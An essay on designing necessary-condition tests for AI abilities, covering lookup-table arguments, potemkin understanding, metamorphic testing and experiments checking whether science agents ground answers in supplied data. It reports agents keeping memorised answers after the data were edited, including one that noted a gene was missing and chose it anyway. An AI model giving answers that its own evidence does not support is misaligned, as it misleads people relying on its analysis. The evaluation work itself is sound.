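The strongest reply to Block appeals to limits on size. Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, asks how large a lookup table would have to be for a task much simpler than conversation. He imagines a person who cannot add, sitting in a room with a book. People outside pass in a sheet of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to hand back the sum.

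Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and continues until he reaches an entry with the answer. Levesque agrees that this person is not adding, but objects that Book A cannot exist. Twenty ten-digit numbers have 200 digits between them, so the book needs 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to store 10^100 entries. The usual estimate for the observable universe is closer to 10^80 atoms, in which case each would have to store even more.

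Sorting the numbers before looking them up would not make the table small enough to build. Their order does not affect the sum, so the table would need only sorted lists. This divides the number of entries by almost 20 factorial, which still leaves about 4 × 10^181. A partial table does no better. Levesque takes 10^20 entries as the most anyone could have built in 2009, and the chance that such a table contains a randomly chosen list is 10^−180.

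Guessing works better than using the partial table, but not by enough to matter. The sums of random lists cluster around 100 billion, but even the best single guess is right only about once in 32 billion attempts. The false-pass rate for both shortcuts is therefore practically zero, so a system that gives the right sum for even one randomly drawn list has almost certainly neither looked it up nor guessed it.

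This depends on drawing the lists at random. If a tester uses a published set of 1,000 lists, a table with 1,000 entries is enough to pass. It also depends on the size of the problem. All the sums of two ten-digit numbers would fit in a table of 10^20 entries, and Levesque accepts that someone who had memorised them would not know how to add. A tester can choose problems with more answers than the program has room to store. A two-terabyte program has 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it cannot hold a separate answer for each of the 10^14 pairs of seven-digit numbers, though it could easily hold the million answers for pairs of three-digit numbers.

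Block can accept all this, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a machine that is only logically possible is enough to refute it. Levesque is concerned with what we may infer about systems that can actually exist. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott cites, similarly argue that the table would count against Turing only if he had meant to define thinking. Turing could still hold that anything that passes his test in the actual world thinks.

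Virginia Savova and Leonid Peshkin raised another difficulty in "Is the Turing Test Good Enough? The Fallacy of Resource-Unbounded Intelligence" (2007). As Levesque reports it, they argued that the right entries depend on the natural, social and cultural environment, so nobody can fix them in advance. Block had already answered a similar objection by saying that his programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. That answer works for current events, but the machine then imitates only someone who is out of touch.

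According to McDermott, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed adding a size limit to the test. The program would have to be small enough to show that it had compressed its information about the world. This would exclude Block's machine, but the test would no longer be purely behavioural, because somebody would have to measure the program.

If nobody can fake something as simple as adding twenty numbers, Levesque finally asks, why should we think that a long, unrestricted conversation in Chinese is easier to fake? The comparison holds for lookup tables, since a judge's first hundred keystrokes, even if limited to letters and spaces, can form about 10^143 sequences. But a sum has only one right answer, whereas a remark has many acceptable replies, so a program can use shortcuts that are neither tables nor understanding. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist, picked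 out key words such as "father" and turned the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The program shows that a system can hold a conversation that engages a person without a huge table or any understanding. It is not a counterexample to Levesque's claim about unrestricted conversation, because anyone who set out to probe it soon exposed its limits.

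### Which general procedure?

Levesque's other books are possible, or nearly so. Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns and carrying, much as children learn to do. Book D handles two columns at a time. Book C uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which the person uses to keep a running total.

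| Book | What the person looks up | Stored sums |
|---|---|---|
| A | The whole list of twenty numbers | 10^200 |
| B | Pairs of single digits | 100 |
| C | Pairs of ten-digit numbers | 10^20 |
| D | Pairs of two-digit numbers | 10,000 |

Books B, C and D all give the correct sum for every list, and Levesque counts a person who has learned any of them as able to add. Strictly, that person can add only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Levesque credits him with more because a small change to the instructions would let him handle longer lists, which is not true of Book A. Levesque also holds that once the table is too large to store, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. He calls any procedure of this kind addition, however odd it looks. He argues from plausibility and does not prove that no other kind of procedure could give the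 right sums.

Success on random lists is good evidence for some general procedure, but it gives no evidence about which one. This hardly matters with addition, because people use the same word for Books B, C and D. It matters much more for claims about evidence. A language model that had learned from its training text that vaccines spoil above 8 degrees could apply this rule to any thermometer reading and ignore the limit stated in the file. This general procedure would pass on a million random readings as long as every file gave 8 degrees as the limit.

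This model would fail if the file gave a different limit. A set of items can distinguish the process only from rival procedures that would answer at least one item differently.

### Why an exam works for people

Teachers face the same problem in theory, but in practice they can reasonably accept that a pupil knows what a haiku is without asking her to classify every possible poem. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few questions are enough for people but the same questions may not be enough for language models.

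They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns each relevant string 1 if the string is valid under that interpretation and 0 if it is not. Only one interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people might have, so every member other than f* is a way a person might misunderstand the concept. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on all of them must be f*.

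A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose, for example, that people misunderstand this in only two ways: some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. A single poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is then a keystone set, because people with either misconception will accept it as a haiku and only those who understand the concept will reject it.

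Suppose a machine accepts a poem only if it mentions an animal. It rejects the poem about the bus, so it gives the keystone answer without understanding haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the story of Potemkin's sham villages. They show that a keystone set designed for people is also a valid test for language models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models might have, is the same as F_h, the set for people, so that models misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

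This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The exam would work just as well if models misunderstood haikus in quite different ways from people, as long as each misunderstanding led to a wrong answer on some keystone question. Exam writers have kept the false-pass rate low for people by learning what mistakes people make, but nobody has a list of the ways models misunderstand haikus, so nobody can confirm that an exam meets even this weaker condition.

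If a model gets 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions, it should get about 95 per cent on other questions from the same source. But Mancoridis and colleagues point out that the score does not predict how well the model will do on other kinds of task, which are what most people want to use it for.

### Correct definitions, incorrect uses

To look for potemkins, the researchers used definitions as their keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models were Llama-3.3, Claude-3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2 per cent were correct.

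When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept by classifying examples, generating an example under set constraints, and editing a text so that it became or stopped being an example. They took some poems from competitions held after the models' training ended, so recall is unlikely to explain correct answers. Economics doctoral students wrote the examples from game theory. For the psychology of bias, behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

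The published failure rates need care because they are not all scaled the same way. A model that guesses at random will classify half the examples correctly, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 mean chance performance. They did not double the rates for generating and editing.

| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% |
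| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

So classifying has the highest published rate but the fewest wrong answers. Among the models, Claude-3.5 did best at generating (a rate of 0.23) and Qwen2-VL did worst (0.62). DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of thought, had about the same rate as DeepSeek-V3 for generating and a higher rate for editing.

A second procedure needs no human graders. The researchers gave a model a question from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. If the model answered correctly, they asked it to write and answer five related questions. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether each answer was right. They also had it write slightly incorrect answers and grade those, so that a model that approved everything would not do well. They counted a potemkin whenever the grade differed from the expected one. The overall rate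 was 0.62 on the doubled scale, which means about 31 per cent of the grades were not as expected.

In one example, Claude correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but rejected this answer when asked to grade it.

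The researchers call their figure a lower bound. When the grader rejects an answer, the model has made a mistake either in answering, if the answer is wrong, or in grading, if it is right. Each unexpected grade therefore reveals at least one mistake, and the figure leaves out wrong answers that the grader accepts. This reasoning is sound for mistakes in general, but it does not show that each mistake is a misunderstanding of the concept. A model asked for a slightly incorrect answer may accidentally write a correct one and then grade it as correct. That model has failed to follow an instruction but may still have understood the concept.

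### What the failure rates support

The paper's boldest claim is that no human would give these combinations of right and wrong answers, but the researchers did not test people on the tasks. They give examples of failures and argue that someone who understood the concept would not fail in these ways. Some examples are convincing, such as a model that explains an alternating rhyme scheme and then completes a poem with a word that does not rhyme. Others need to be compared with how often people fail. A student who can define a dominant strategy may still slip when constructing a three-player game in which exactly one player has one. Without a human error rate, the paper cannot show how much of the 40 per cent is peculiar to models.

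Definitions are also a doubtful keystone for people, who can memorise them without understanding the concept. To address this objection, Mancoridis and colleagues ran a further analysis in which a model had to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. They counted the concept as understood if the model then answered ten more such questions correctly. The longer keystone improved the results only modestly. This answers part of the objection, but ten correct answers is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90 per cent of the time on each question would meet it in only 35 per cent of cases.

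A deeper difficulty is that the framework defines a system's interpretation as one fixed function from strings to 1 or 0. This definition suits a system that is consistently wrong about a concept better than one that is inconsistent. When the researchers asked models to produce an example of a concept and later to classify it, the models contradicted themselves in about 11 per cent of cases. A system that treats the same string as valid on one occasion and invalid on another has no single interpretation to compare with f*.

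Which models do worst also depends on the measure. GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 contradicted themselves far more often than the others when classifying their own examples, but had two of the three lowest rates in the MMLU procedure. o3-mini, which the researchers added for these two measures, shows the reverse pattern, scoring 0.03 for self-contradiction and 0.66 in the MMLU procedure. If both measured how well a model grasps concepts, they should rank the models roughly the same way. The questions differ, which may explain some of the mismatch.

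All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failure rates describe systems several generations older than those of late 2026 and should not be quoted as current. The argument about exams will date more slowly. If a new model used all 32 concepts correctly, that would show that its definitions were backed by use in these cases, but not that a good exam result guarantees understanding in models generally, or of a concept that nobody has tested in use.

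None of this weakens the study's main result about passing, which is that correct definitions did not guarantee correct use. The models passed the definition test 94 per cent of the time, but often then failed at tasks they would be expected to do if a correct definition proved understanding. The result holds whether they failed because they lacked understanding or because of some other obstacle.

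### Matching human choices

A system might pass in a stronger sense by matching people closely, in their mistakes and hesitations as well as their correct answers. Marcel Binz and colleagues took this approach with Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that they trained further on transcripts of more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in many different tasks, and its developers presented it as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition.

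Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accept that Centaur's predictions are good but reject the conclusion. They call the mistake the ascription fallacy, which observers commit when they see a system perform like people and credit it with the mechanism that explains the performance in people. Centaur's developers trained it to reproduce human responses, so we would expect a close match whatever mechanism it uses.

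They make their case with the two-step task, which psychologists use to study planning. A participant chooses between two options. Each usually leads to its own second choice but occasionally to the other's, and the second choice may bring a reward. Suppose a reward follows one of the unusual transitions. A participant who simply repeats whatever was rewarded will make the same first choice again, but one who keeps track of how the task works will switch, because the other option leads more often to the second choice where she won. Switching is therefore a behavioural signature of planning.

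Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of the task's structure, without training them on it. These models matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. Centaur's developers had also reported that further training brought its internal activity closer to human brain activity. Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without that training reached similarly high agreement with brain scans.

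These results undercut any argument that relies on what is special about Centaur, because if models without its training do as well, its score is not evidence that the training gave it human-like mechanisms. They are weaker evidence against the view that language models in general share some mechanism with people, since the rival models could have that mechanism too. Da Pelo and colleagues deny that these models meet the structural conditions for being plausible models of human cognition, but they base this on comparing the models' design with theories of cognition, and the matching scores do not establish it. A simple program whose workings everybody understood would have been a more decisive rival, as Book A is for addition. A non-significant difference also does not show that two systems perform equally well, because a small experiment can miss a real difference.

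The framework uses the Minimal Cognitive Grid rather than performance alone to assess systems. The grid rates a system on how closely its design follows the structure of human cognition and not just its function, how general the system is, and how closely its performance matches that of people. Structural similarity is a matter of degree, because a complete copy would explain nothing. Da Pelo and colleagues illustrate this with a joke by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one.

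The grid suits the claim made for Centaur, which was about human cognition. A low rating would not show that a system cannot weigh evidence or draw inferences at all. Block's Martians would also get a low rating for structure, and he had good reason to call them intelligent.

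## How is a necessary-condition test built?

Building a necessary-condition test takes six steps. The tester states the claim about the process, derives a signature that every form of the process must show, and lists the shortcuts that could also produce that signature. She then writes counterfactual versions of the test items to block those shortcuts, sets the pass mark, and tries the test on systems known to have or lack the process.

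### The claim and its signature

Small changes in the claim alter what the tester should look for. Suppose the thermometer in the vaccine box shows a high of 400 degrees. If the company claims its model derives its answers from the file alone, the model must answer no. If the company claims the model weighs the file against what it already knows, the model may reply that the thermometer is broken and that it cannot say. The tester has to decide which claim she is testing before she can score that reply.

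The signature must also hold for every form of the process that the claim covers. Children write down the digits they carry when they add, but in Levesque's summation room the person with Book C looks up the sums of whole ten-digit numbers and carries nothing. A test that required carried digits would fail that person, whom Levesque counts as able to add. Similarly, a test that required a chain of thought mentioning the thermometer would fail a model that compared the two temperatures without writing about them. The tester can check for this by trying to describe a system that has the process but doesn't show the behaviour. If she succeeds, she needs a weaker signature or another auxiliary assumption.

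### Signatures from software testing

Software testers often have to judge a program without knowing the correct output. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) calls this the test oracle problem, an oracle being whatever supplies the correct output for a given input. It credits Chen and colleagues with a way to ease the problem, metamorphic testing, in which the tester runs the program on several related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be.

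*LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025) uses f(x) = x² as an example. A tester may not know the square of 7,391.6, but she knows that −7,391.6 has the same square, so if the program gives two different answers, at least one is wrong. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) states the general form, which is that if a program is correct on a set of inputs, a certain relation holds between those inputs and their outputs. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines a metamorphic relation as a "necessary property" of the function.

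A program that squares its input must return the same output for x and −x, but passing this check is not sufficient to show that a program computes squares. A program that returns the absolute value of x also passes. Doubling the input rules out that program, because the square should become four times as large. A program that computes 3x² passes both checks, but one known answer, such as f(1) = 1, rules it out.

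A metamorphic relation is necessary for a program to be correct, but a minimal signature has to be necessary for a system to have a process, and a system can have the process and still make errors. A tester who borrows a relation from software testing therefore has to ask how often a system with the process would satisfy it, and should not conclude from a single violation that the process is absent. *Bug or not Bug?* similarly treats a violation in an ordinary program as a strong sign of a fault, not as proof.

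Language adds a further difficulty because an edit meant to preserve meaning may change it. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collects 191 relations from the literature, implements 36 of them, and runs 561,297 groups of related inputs on three language models. It reports that false alarms remain a major challenge and are hard to eliminate because language is ambiguous. If a tester replaces "bank" with "lender" in a sentence about a river, a model that reads carefully should change its answer. Items like this lower the true-pass rate because the test counts that change as a failure.

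*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to language processing before today's chatbots. It introduced CheckList, a method that includes two kinds of test modelled on metamorphic relations. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output. In a directional expectation test, the change should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Neither test needs a correct answer for the original text, so the tester can run both on unlabelled text.

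Ribeiro and colleagues tried both on commercial programs that rate whether a text is positive or negative, using tweets to airlines. Changing a place name, such as Cuba to Canada, should not affect the rating, but Google's program failed this test 20.8 per cent of the time. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" should not make the rating more positive, and the same program failed that test 34.6 per cent of the time. These programs date from 2019, so the figures are out of date, but the method is still in use. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits to test large language models.

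The insult test shows how little a minimal signature may require. A program failed only if its rating rose by more than 0.1, so one that ignored the insult would have passed. Passing is therefore almost worthless as evidence for a program, though failing is strong evidence against it. A program that rated every text as neutral would pass both this test and the place-name test. CheckList guards against such programs with a third kind of test, which uses simple sentences whose correct ratings are known. Google's and Amazon's programs failed every item in one set, where the writer denied some praise but separated the two with an aside.

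### Human habits

Psychology may be another source of signatures, because experimenters have recorded how people behave in thousands of tasks. Some of the patterns people reliably show, however, may be human habits that a machine could lack while performing the task just as well. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *CogArena*. They had four inexpensive models complete ten psychological experiments through a web browser, as online volunteers do, and checked the results for 39 behavioural signatures. They call a signature a capacity if a normative model of the task, meaning a theory of how to do it well, predicts the same pattern, and a bias if it departs from the normative model or reflects a preference that no such model prescribes. By this standard, 33 are capacities and six are biases.

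The prisoner's dilemma provides an example of both a capacity and a bias. In every round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher score in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent's opponent copies the agent's move from the previous round, so over fifteen rounds the best policy is to cooperate in every round except the last. Cooperating after the opponent has cooperated is therefore a capacity. People also tend to retaliate after a defection, but the best policy is to return to cooperating immediately, so retaliation is a bias.

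Where the researchers had enough data, the agents reproduced the capacity signatures in 31 per cent of cases and the bias signatures in 66 per cent. Averaging the two figures would have overstated what the agents can do. For example, in every session that could be scored for this, the agents preferred to save the larger group in moral dilemmas. This makes them resemble people but doesn't show that they reason well about the dilemmas. The resemblance would be relevant to a claim like the one Centaur's developers made about human cognition.

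Some of the labels are debatable. For example, seven of the capacities are patterns in response time, such as getting faster over successive rounds, and a machine can surely make good decisions without speeding up. The agents showed these patterns in only 30 of 217 cases. Excluding these patterns raises the figure for capacities to 36 per cent, which still leaves a gap.

A capacity signature is a sign that an agent does a task well, but an agent can carry out a process badly. In one experiment, the agent gathers rewards in a patch and decides when to move on. A good forager stays longer when travel is costly. No session showed this effect, and the agents chose to stay in 96 per cent of their decisions. A forager who considered the cost of travel but badly overestimated it might do the same. A tester can therefore use the normative model to identify the patterns that good performance requires,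 but she still has to argue that the process requires them.

### Shortcuts and controls

A tester can often find shortcuts by working out how she would cheat. She might remember the item, eliminate the other options, react to a surface feature, or use an accidental clue. For each shortcut she can name, she needs a version of the item on which that shortcut leads to the wrong response.

In the vaccine test, she can check this on paper by imagining four small programs. One compares the thermometer reading with the limit stated in the file, and the other three take shortcuts. The second column gives the correct answers.

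| File | Compares reading with stated limit | Always says yes | Says no to any two-digit temperature | Always applies an 8-degree limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 8, high of 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same file, new driver's name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit 8, reading deleted | Cannot say | Yes | Yes | Cannot say |
| Limit 8, high of 15 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Limit 20, high of 15 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

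Only the file with the 20-degree limit exposes the program that always applies an 8-degree limit. Changing the driver's name exposes none of the three, but it would catch a model that changed its answer whenever anything in the file changed.

These programs also serve as controls, because the tester knows how each one works. If the program that compares the numbers fails, she has made the test too hard or marked it wrongly. If a shortcut program passes, she has to add another version. She has no language model that she knows can reason to use as a control, so the programs show only that the test works against the shortcuts on her list.

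Fernandez and colleagues used a program that presses random keys as a system known to lack the process, and ran it through every experiment ten times. An early version of the scoring was too lenient because one signature required only that the agent sometimes cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which random play does automatically. They replaced it with a requirement to cooperate more than half the time after the opponent has cooperated, which the random program never met. The language models met it in all twelve sessions that could be scored. This is weak evidence that they were responding to their opponents, because a program that cooperates in every round, whatever its opponent does, also meets the requirement.

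People are the obvious choice for a system known to have the process. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that no human participants have yet taken their versions of the experiments. They draw their expected patterns from earlier studies that used somewhat different materials, so a failure might reflect the changes to the task rather than a missing process.

The tester should also set the pass mark before she sees any answers, since choosing it afterwards makes the test less severe. She should check that a system with the process could reach that mark. One CogArena signature is a preference for saving pedestrians who obey the law, which people show in 68 per cent of choices. Each session has six such choices, and an agent has to save the law-abiding group in all six for the result to be statistically significant. If its choices were independent, an agent with exactly the human preference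 would do this only about 10 per cent of the time. Fernandez and colleagues recognise that a failure on so few trials means little, and estimate that about fifty would be needed. They removed another signature that had only four trials, because random choices produce a perfect score one time in sixteen, so even a perfect score would not have been significant at the 5 per cent level.

They also distinguish an absent signature from one that a session cannot test. An agent that always cooperates never faces a defection from an opponent that copies its moves, so nobody can see whether it would retaliate. Only one of 40 sessions allowed that comparison. In another experiment, the agents had to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, but the browser software gave them single screenshots, which contain no movement. Overall, 32 per cent of the attempted measurements were untestable. Counting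 them as failures would have treated missing data as evidence that the behaviour was absent.

### Deleting and swapping genes

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, carry out most of these steps on AI agents that analyse biological data. An agent here is a language model that can write code, run it, read the output and continue until it has an answer. Benchmarks for such agents supply a question and a dataset and compare the final answer with a fixed key. Zhang and Li test whether a correct answer came from the data supplied in that run, a property they call evidence grounding.

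The main material is 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of single cells. The data are large tables that record how active each gene is in each cell. One question asks which of four genes served as the marker for endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The benchmark's answer is PECAM1.

For every question, Zhang and Li chose a reference statistic in advance. Here it is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and the gene with the highest value is the answer the data support. They then made three edited versions of the data. The null version leaves the evidence intact, the withdrawal version removes it, and the flip version makes it support a different option. They recomputed the statistic on every file, so before any agent saw the data, they knew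 how the correct answer should change. Sixteen runs by six agents gave these results on the PECAM1 question.

| Version | Edit | Answer the data support | Runs that responded as required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | 16 of 16 |
| Null | Cells and genes reordered, labels of cells and donors replaced | PECAM1 | 16 of 16 |
| Withdrawal | PECAM1 deleted | None | 3 of 16 |
| Flip | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | 5 of 16 |

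In one withdrawal run, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that PECAM1 was not in the dataset and then chose it anyway as "the only option left". The benchmark gave the model full marks.

An edit can leave traces unrelated to the evidence. During development, an agent detected a swap through a file name stored in the header of a compressed file. Zhang and Li therefore ran every file, including the originals, through the same program, which removed such traces and any precomputed summaries of the unedited data.

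Their main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, combines three runs on the same question. Let a(E), a(W) and a(F) be the agent's answers on the original, withdrawal and flip versions. Let k be the key and k′ the answer that the flipped data support. Then

EGA = Pr[ a(E) = k, and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent flags W), and a(F) = k′ ]

where flagging W means stating that the data do not support an answer. An agent that guessed at random among four options and never flagged anything would score 1/4 × 3/4 × 1/4, or about 5 per cent. Even an agent that always used the data would score below 100 per cent if it made occasional errors. If it responded correctly on each version 95 per cent of the time, independently, it would score 86 per cent. The null version is not part of the formula. Zhang and Li use it to check that answers don't change merely because the file has changed, and the Claude agents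 gave the same answer 98 per cent of the time, exactly as often as when they ran twice on the original data.

### Why one run is not enough

Zhang and Li prove that a single run cannot show whether an answer is grounded, even if the grader sees all the code and output. For any run on the original data, one can describe two agents that both produce exactly that run but would respond differently to flipped data: one would switch to the newly supported answer, and the other would keep the old one. Only one of them meets the definition of grounding, but a grader who sees only the original run has the same information about both and must give them the same mark.

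The construction resembles Moore's machine with a counter, except that the two agents diverge when the data change rather than after a certain number of steps. The result follows almost directly from defining grounding by what an agent would do with other data. A single run can still be good evidence. If an agent computes the right statistic and reports the gene with the highest value, a grader can reasonably think it more likely to follow a flip than an agent that opened no files. The proof rules out only certainty, which Zhang and Li's three runs cannot provide either, for the same reason.

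### What the agents did

Across the 18 questions, the three Claude agents were 95 per cent accurate with the data and 83 per cent accurate with only the question and a short background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41 per cent. Two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were similarly accurate with the data and had evidence-grounded accuracies of 33 and 35 per cent.

After withdrawal, the Claude agents' answers still earned 77 per cent of the available credit. In 35 per cent of these runs, the agents stated that the question could not be answered from the data, but in most of those runs they still gave the original answer. After a flip, they followed the new evidence in 61 per cent of runs and kept the old answer in 30 per cent.

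The withdrawal result is harder to interpret than the flip result because an agent can keep its answer while still using the data. When PECAM1 is missing, the data still show that the other three genes are poor markers for endothelial cells. An agent that is told one of the four options is right can properly infer that it must be the missing one. Zhang and Li call this pattern elimination, and their formula gives it no credit unless the agent also flags the gap. In thirteen runs on the PECAM1 question, the agent described the data as giving partial support, which is a fair description of an answer reached by elimination.

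When Zhang and Li let the Claude agents answer that the data were insufficient, the agents did so in 57 per cent of withdrawal runs and never on intact data. Credit after withdrawal fell from 77 to 31 per cent. Many of the earlier answers therefore depended on the forced choice, and the credit that agents still gave when they could decline is better evidence of a problem.

Zhang and Li next tested whether prior knowledge was competing with the data. They took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name in the questions and the data with a meaningless code. The evidence stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recall what a named gene usually does.

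| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Runs that followed the flip | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy without data fell almost to chance, which confirms that hiding the names removed most of the shortcut. Accuracy with data hardly changed, so the agents could do the analysis. This serves as a positive control, because the same agents nearly always followed the same evidence when they had little else to rely on. An inability to read the files therefore can't explain their failures on the named versions.

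One result fits this explanation less well. If recall prevented agents from following flips, they should have followed fewer flips on questions they could answer without data. In the main experiment, they followed 62 per cent of flips when their answer without data was correct and 57 per cent when it was incorrect. Zhang and Li reasonably give more weight to the experiment with hidden names, because it changes what the agents can recall and otherwise keeps the questions the same.

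### Stubbornness or sensible doubt?

A scientist who finds a result that contradicts well-established biology may rightly suspect the data. Rods and cones are the two kinds of light-sensitive cell in the eye, and RHO is the gene for the pigment in rods. In one flip version, Zhang and Li moved RHO's activity from rods to cones. Claude Sonnet 5 found the highest activity in cones, concluded that the RHO column looked wrongly labelled, and answered "rods" from its knowledge of biology. It was right to suspect the column, which Zhang and Li had altered.

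The wording of some questions strengthens the objection. An agent could read the hamstring question, about which marker "was used to identify endothelial cells", as a question about what the original researchers did, which no edit to the file would change.

Hiding the gene names doesn't answer the objection, because it doesn't distinguish an agent that ignored data out of habit from one that sensibly distrusted implausible data. Both would follow more flips, the first because it would have nothing to recall and the second because data about unnamed genes cannot look implausible.

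Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. They add that agents were only slightly more willing to follow flips that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells (67 per cent). The results for individual questions weaken this second reply. Of the seven questions about proportions, the Claude agents followed every flip on four, two-thirds of flips on one, and none on the other two. Zhang and Li say that one of the two questions with no successes can be analysed in another defensible way. The one remaining question with no successes is weak evidence that plausibility made little difference.

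The missing explanations are better evidence, because an agent that rejects data for a good reason ought to say so, as Sonnet did about RHO. The agents also rated how well the data supported their answers. Those that kept the old answer after a flip claimed full support 13 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for those that followed the flip. Most agents that kept the old answer were therefore not presenting a recalled answer as a finding from the data, even though the benchmark counted them as doing so.

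How much the objection matters depends on the claim being tested. Sonnet's answer about rods, however sensible, fails if the claim is that the agent derived its answer from the supplied data, but it may be a success if the claim is that the agent weighs evidence. Zhang and Li say that their measure penalises only a lack of responsiveness to new evidence, not prior knowledge. In practice, it gives no credit to an agent whose prior knowledge is strong enough to outweigh one suspicious file. To test whether an agent weighs evidence, a tester could use facts about which nobody has strong expectations, or vary the strength of the contrary evidence and see whether the agent eventually changes its answer.

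The sample limits conclusions about particular models. BAISBench has 193 questions of this kind, and a single statistic could decide only 22. Zhang and Li dropped four of these because the original data did not support the answer key. The remaining 18 are not a random sample of scientific work, and repeated runs do not make up for the small number of questions. Allowing for this, Zhang and Li estimate that Opus 5.5 followed between 39 and 80 per cent of flips, and Claude Haiku 4.5 between 52 and 91 per cent. These ranges overlap too much to show which model is more responsive. Haiku had the lowest accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, but this reversal was not statistically significant across the six agents. The effect of hiding gene names is better supported, since its 95 per cent interval excludes zero even with only ten questions.

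### Marking the response to a change

Edited data need a new marking scheme. If a benchmark keeps its original answer key after the data are flipped, an agent can score higher by ignoring the evidence than by following it. When Zhang and Li compared pairs of runs on flipped data, the run that followed the evidence had the lower benchmark score in nearly nine out of ten pairs. Language models acting as judges also preferred the run that didn't follow the evidence when they were given the old key, even though they could see a record of the agent's analysis. Instructing them to mark down any answer that the agent's own analysis didn't support largely reversed this preference on flipped data.

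An agent can also respond correctly to a change while getting every answer wrong. Zhang and Li used four synthetic genetics problems with numerical answers. In one of them, swapping the patient and control samples changes the correct answer from 2.40 to −2.40. Opus 5.5 answered 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 after the swap. The benchmark scored both answers zero because neither was close enough, and it would have given the same scores to an agent that ignored the swap. A metamorphic relation that checks for the sign reversal distinguishes the two agents. For a claim about whether an agent follows the evidence, the change of sign matters more than the error in size, although an agent can follow the evidence in this sense and still analyse it poorly.

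### A test that singles out the mechanism

Some critics want more from a test than a necessary condition. Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that a benchmark is built on a theory of the ability it is meant to measure, usually one that nobody has examined. Developers then improve their systems on the benchmark, and people gradually come to define the ability as whatever the benchmark rewards.

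He proposes a procedure that, like the one above, begins with the claim. The tester identifies the claim's theoretical assumptions, derives what they require of the system's design and surroundings, and checks whether the proposed test can distinguish the claimed mechanism from simpler substitutes. A test fails this check if a system without the mechanism can pass it, or if the test cannot uniquely identify a system that has the mechanism.

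Kalaitzidis applies this to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn on their own. They suggest measuring how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task, compared with people. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could match people on this measure without learning in the way the proposal describes. One theory behind the proposal holds that learning is the continuous correction of errors through feedback from the surroundings. He would test for that by interrupting the feedback and seeing whether the system stopped adapting.

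His standard would make a pass informative. It also forces testers to consider the false-pass rate before they publish a score, and directs them towards experiments that interfere with the supposed mechanism. But taken literally, it requires a false-pass rate of zero, and Block's table of conversations and Moore's machines show that no finite test of behaviour alone can achieve this. Every behavioural test would then fail the standard, even the careful ones, so it could not help a tester choose between them. It would also rule out every hoop test, however informative a failure might be.

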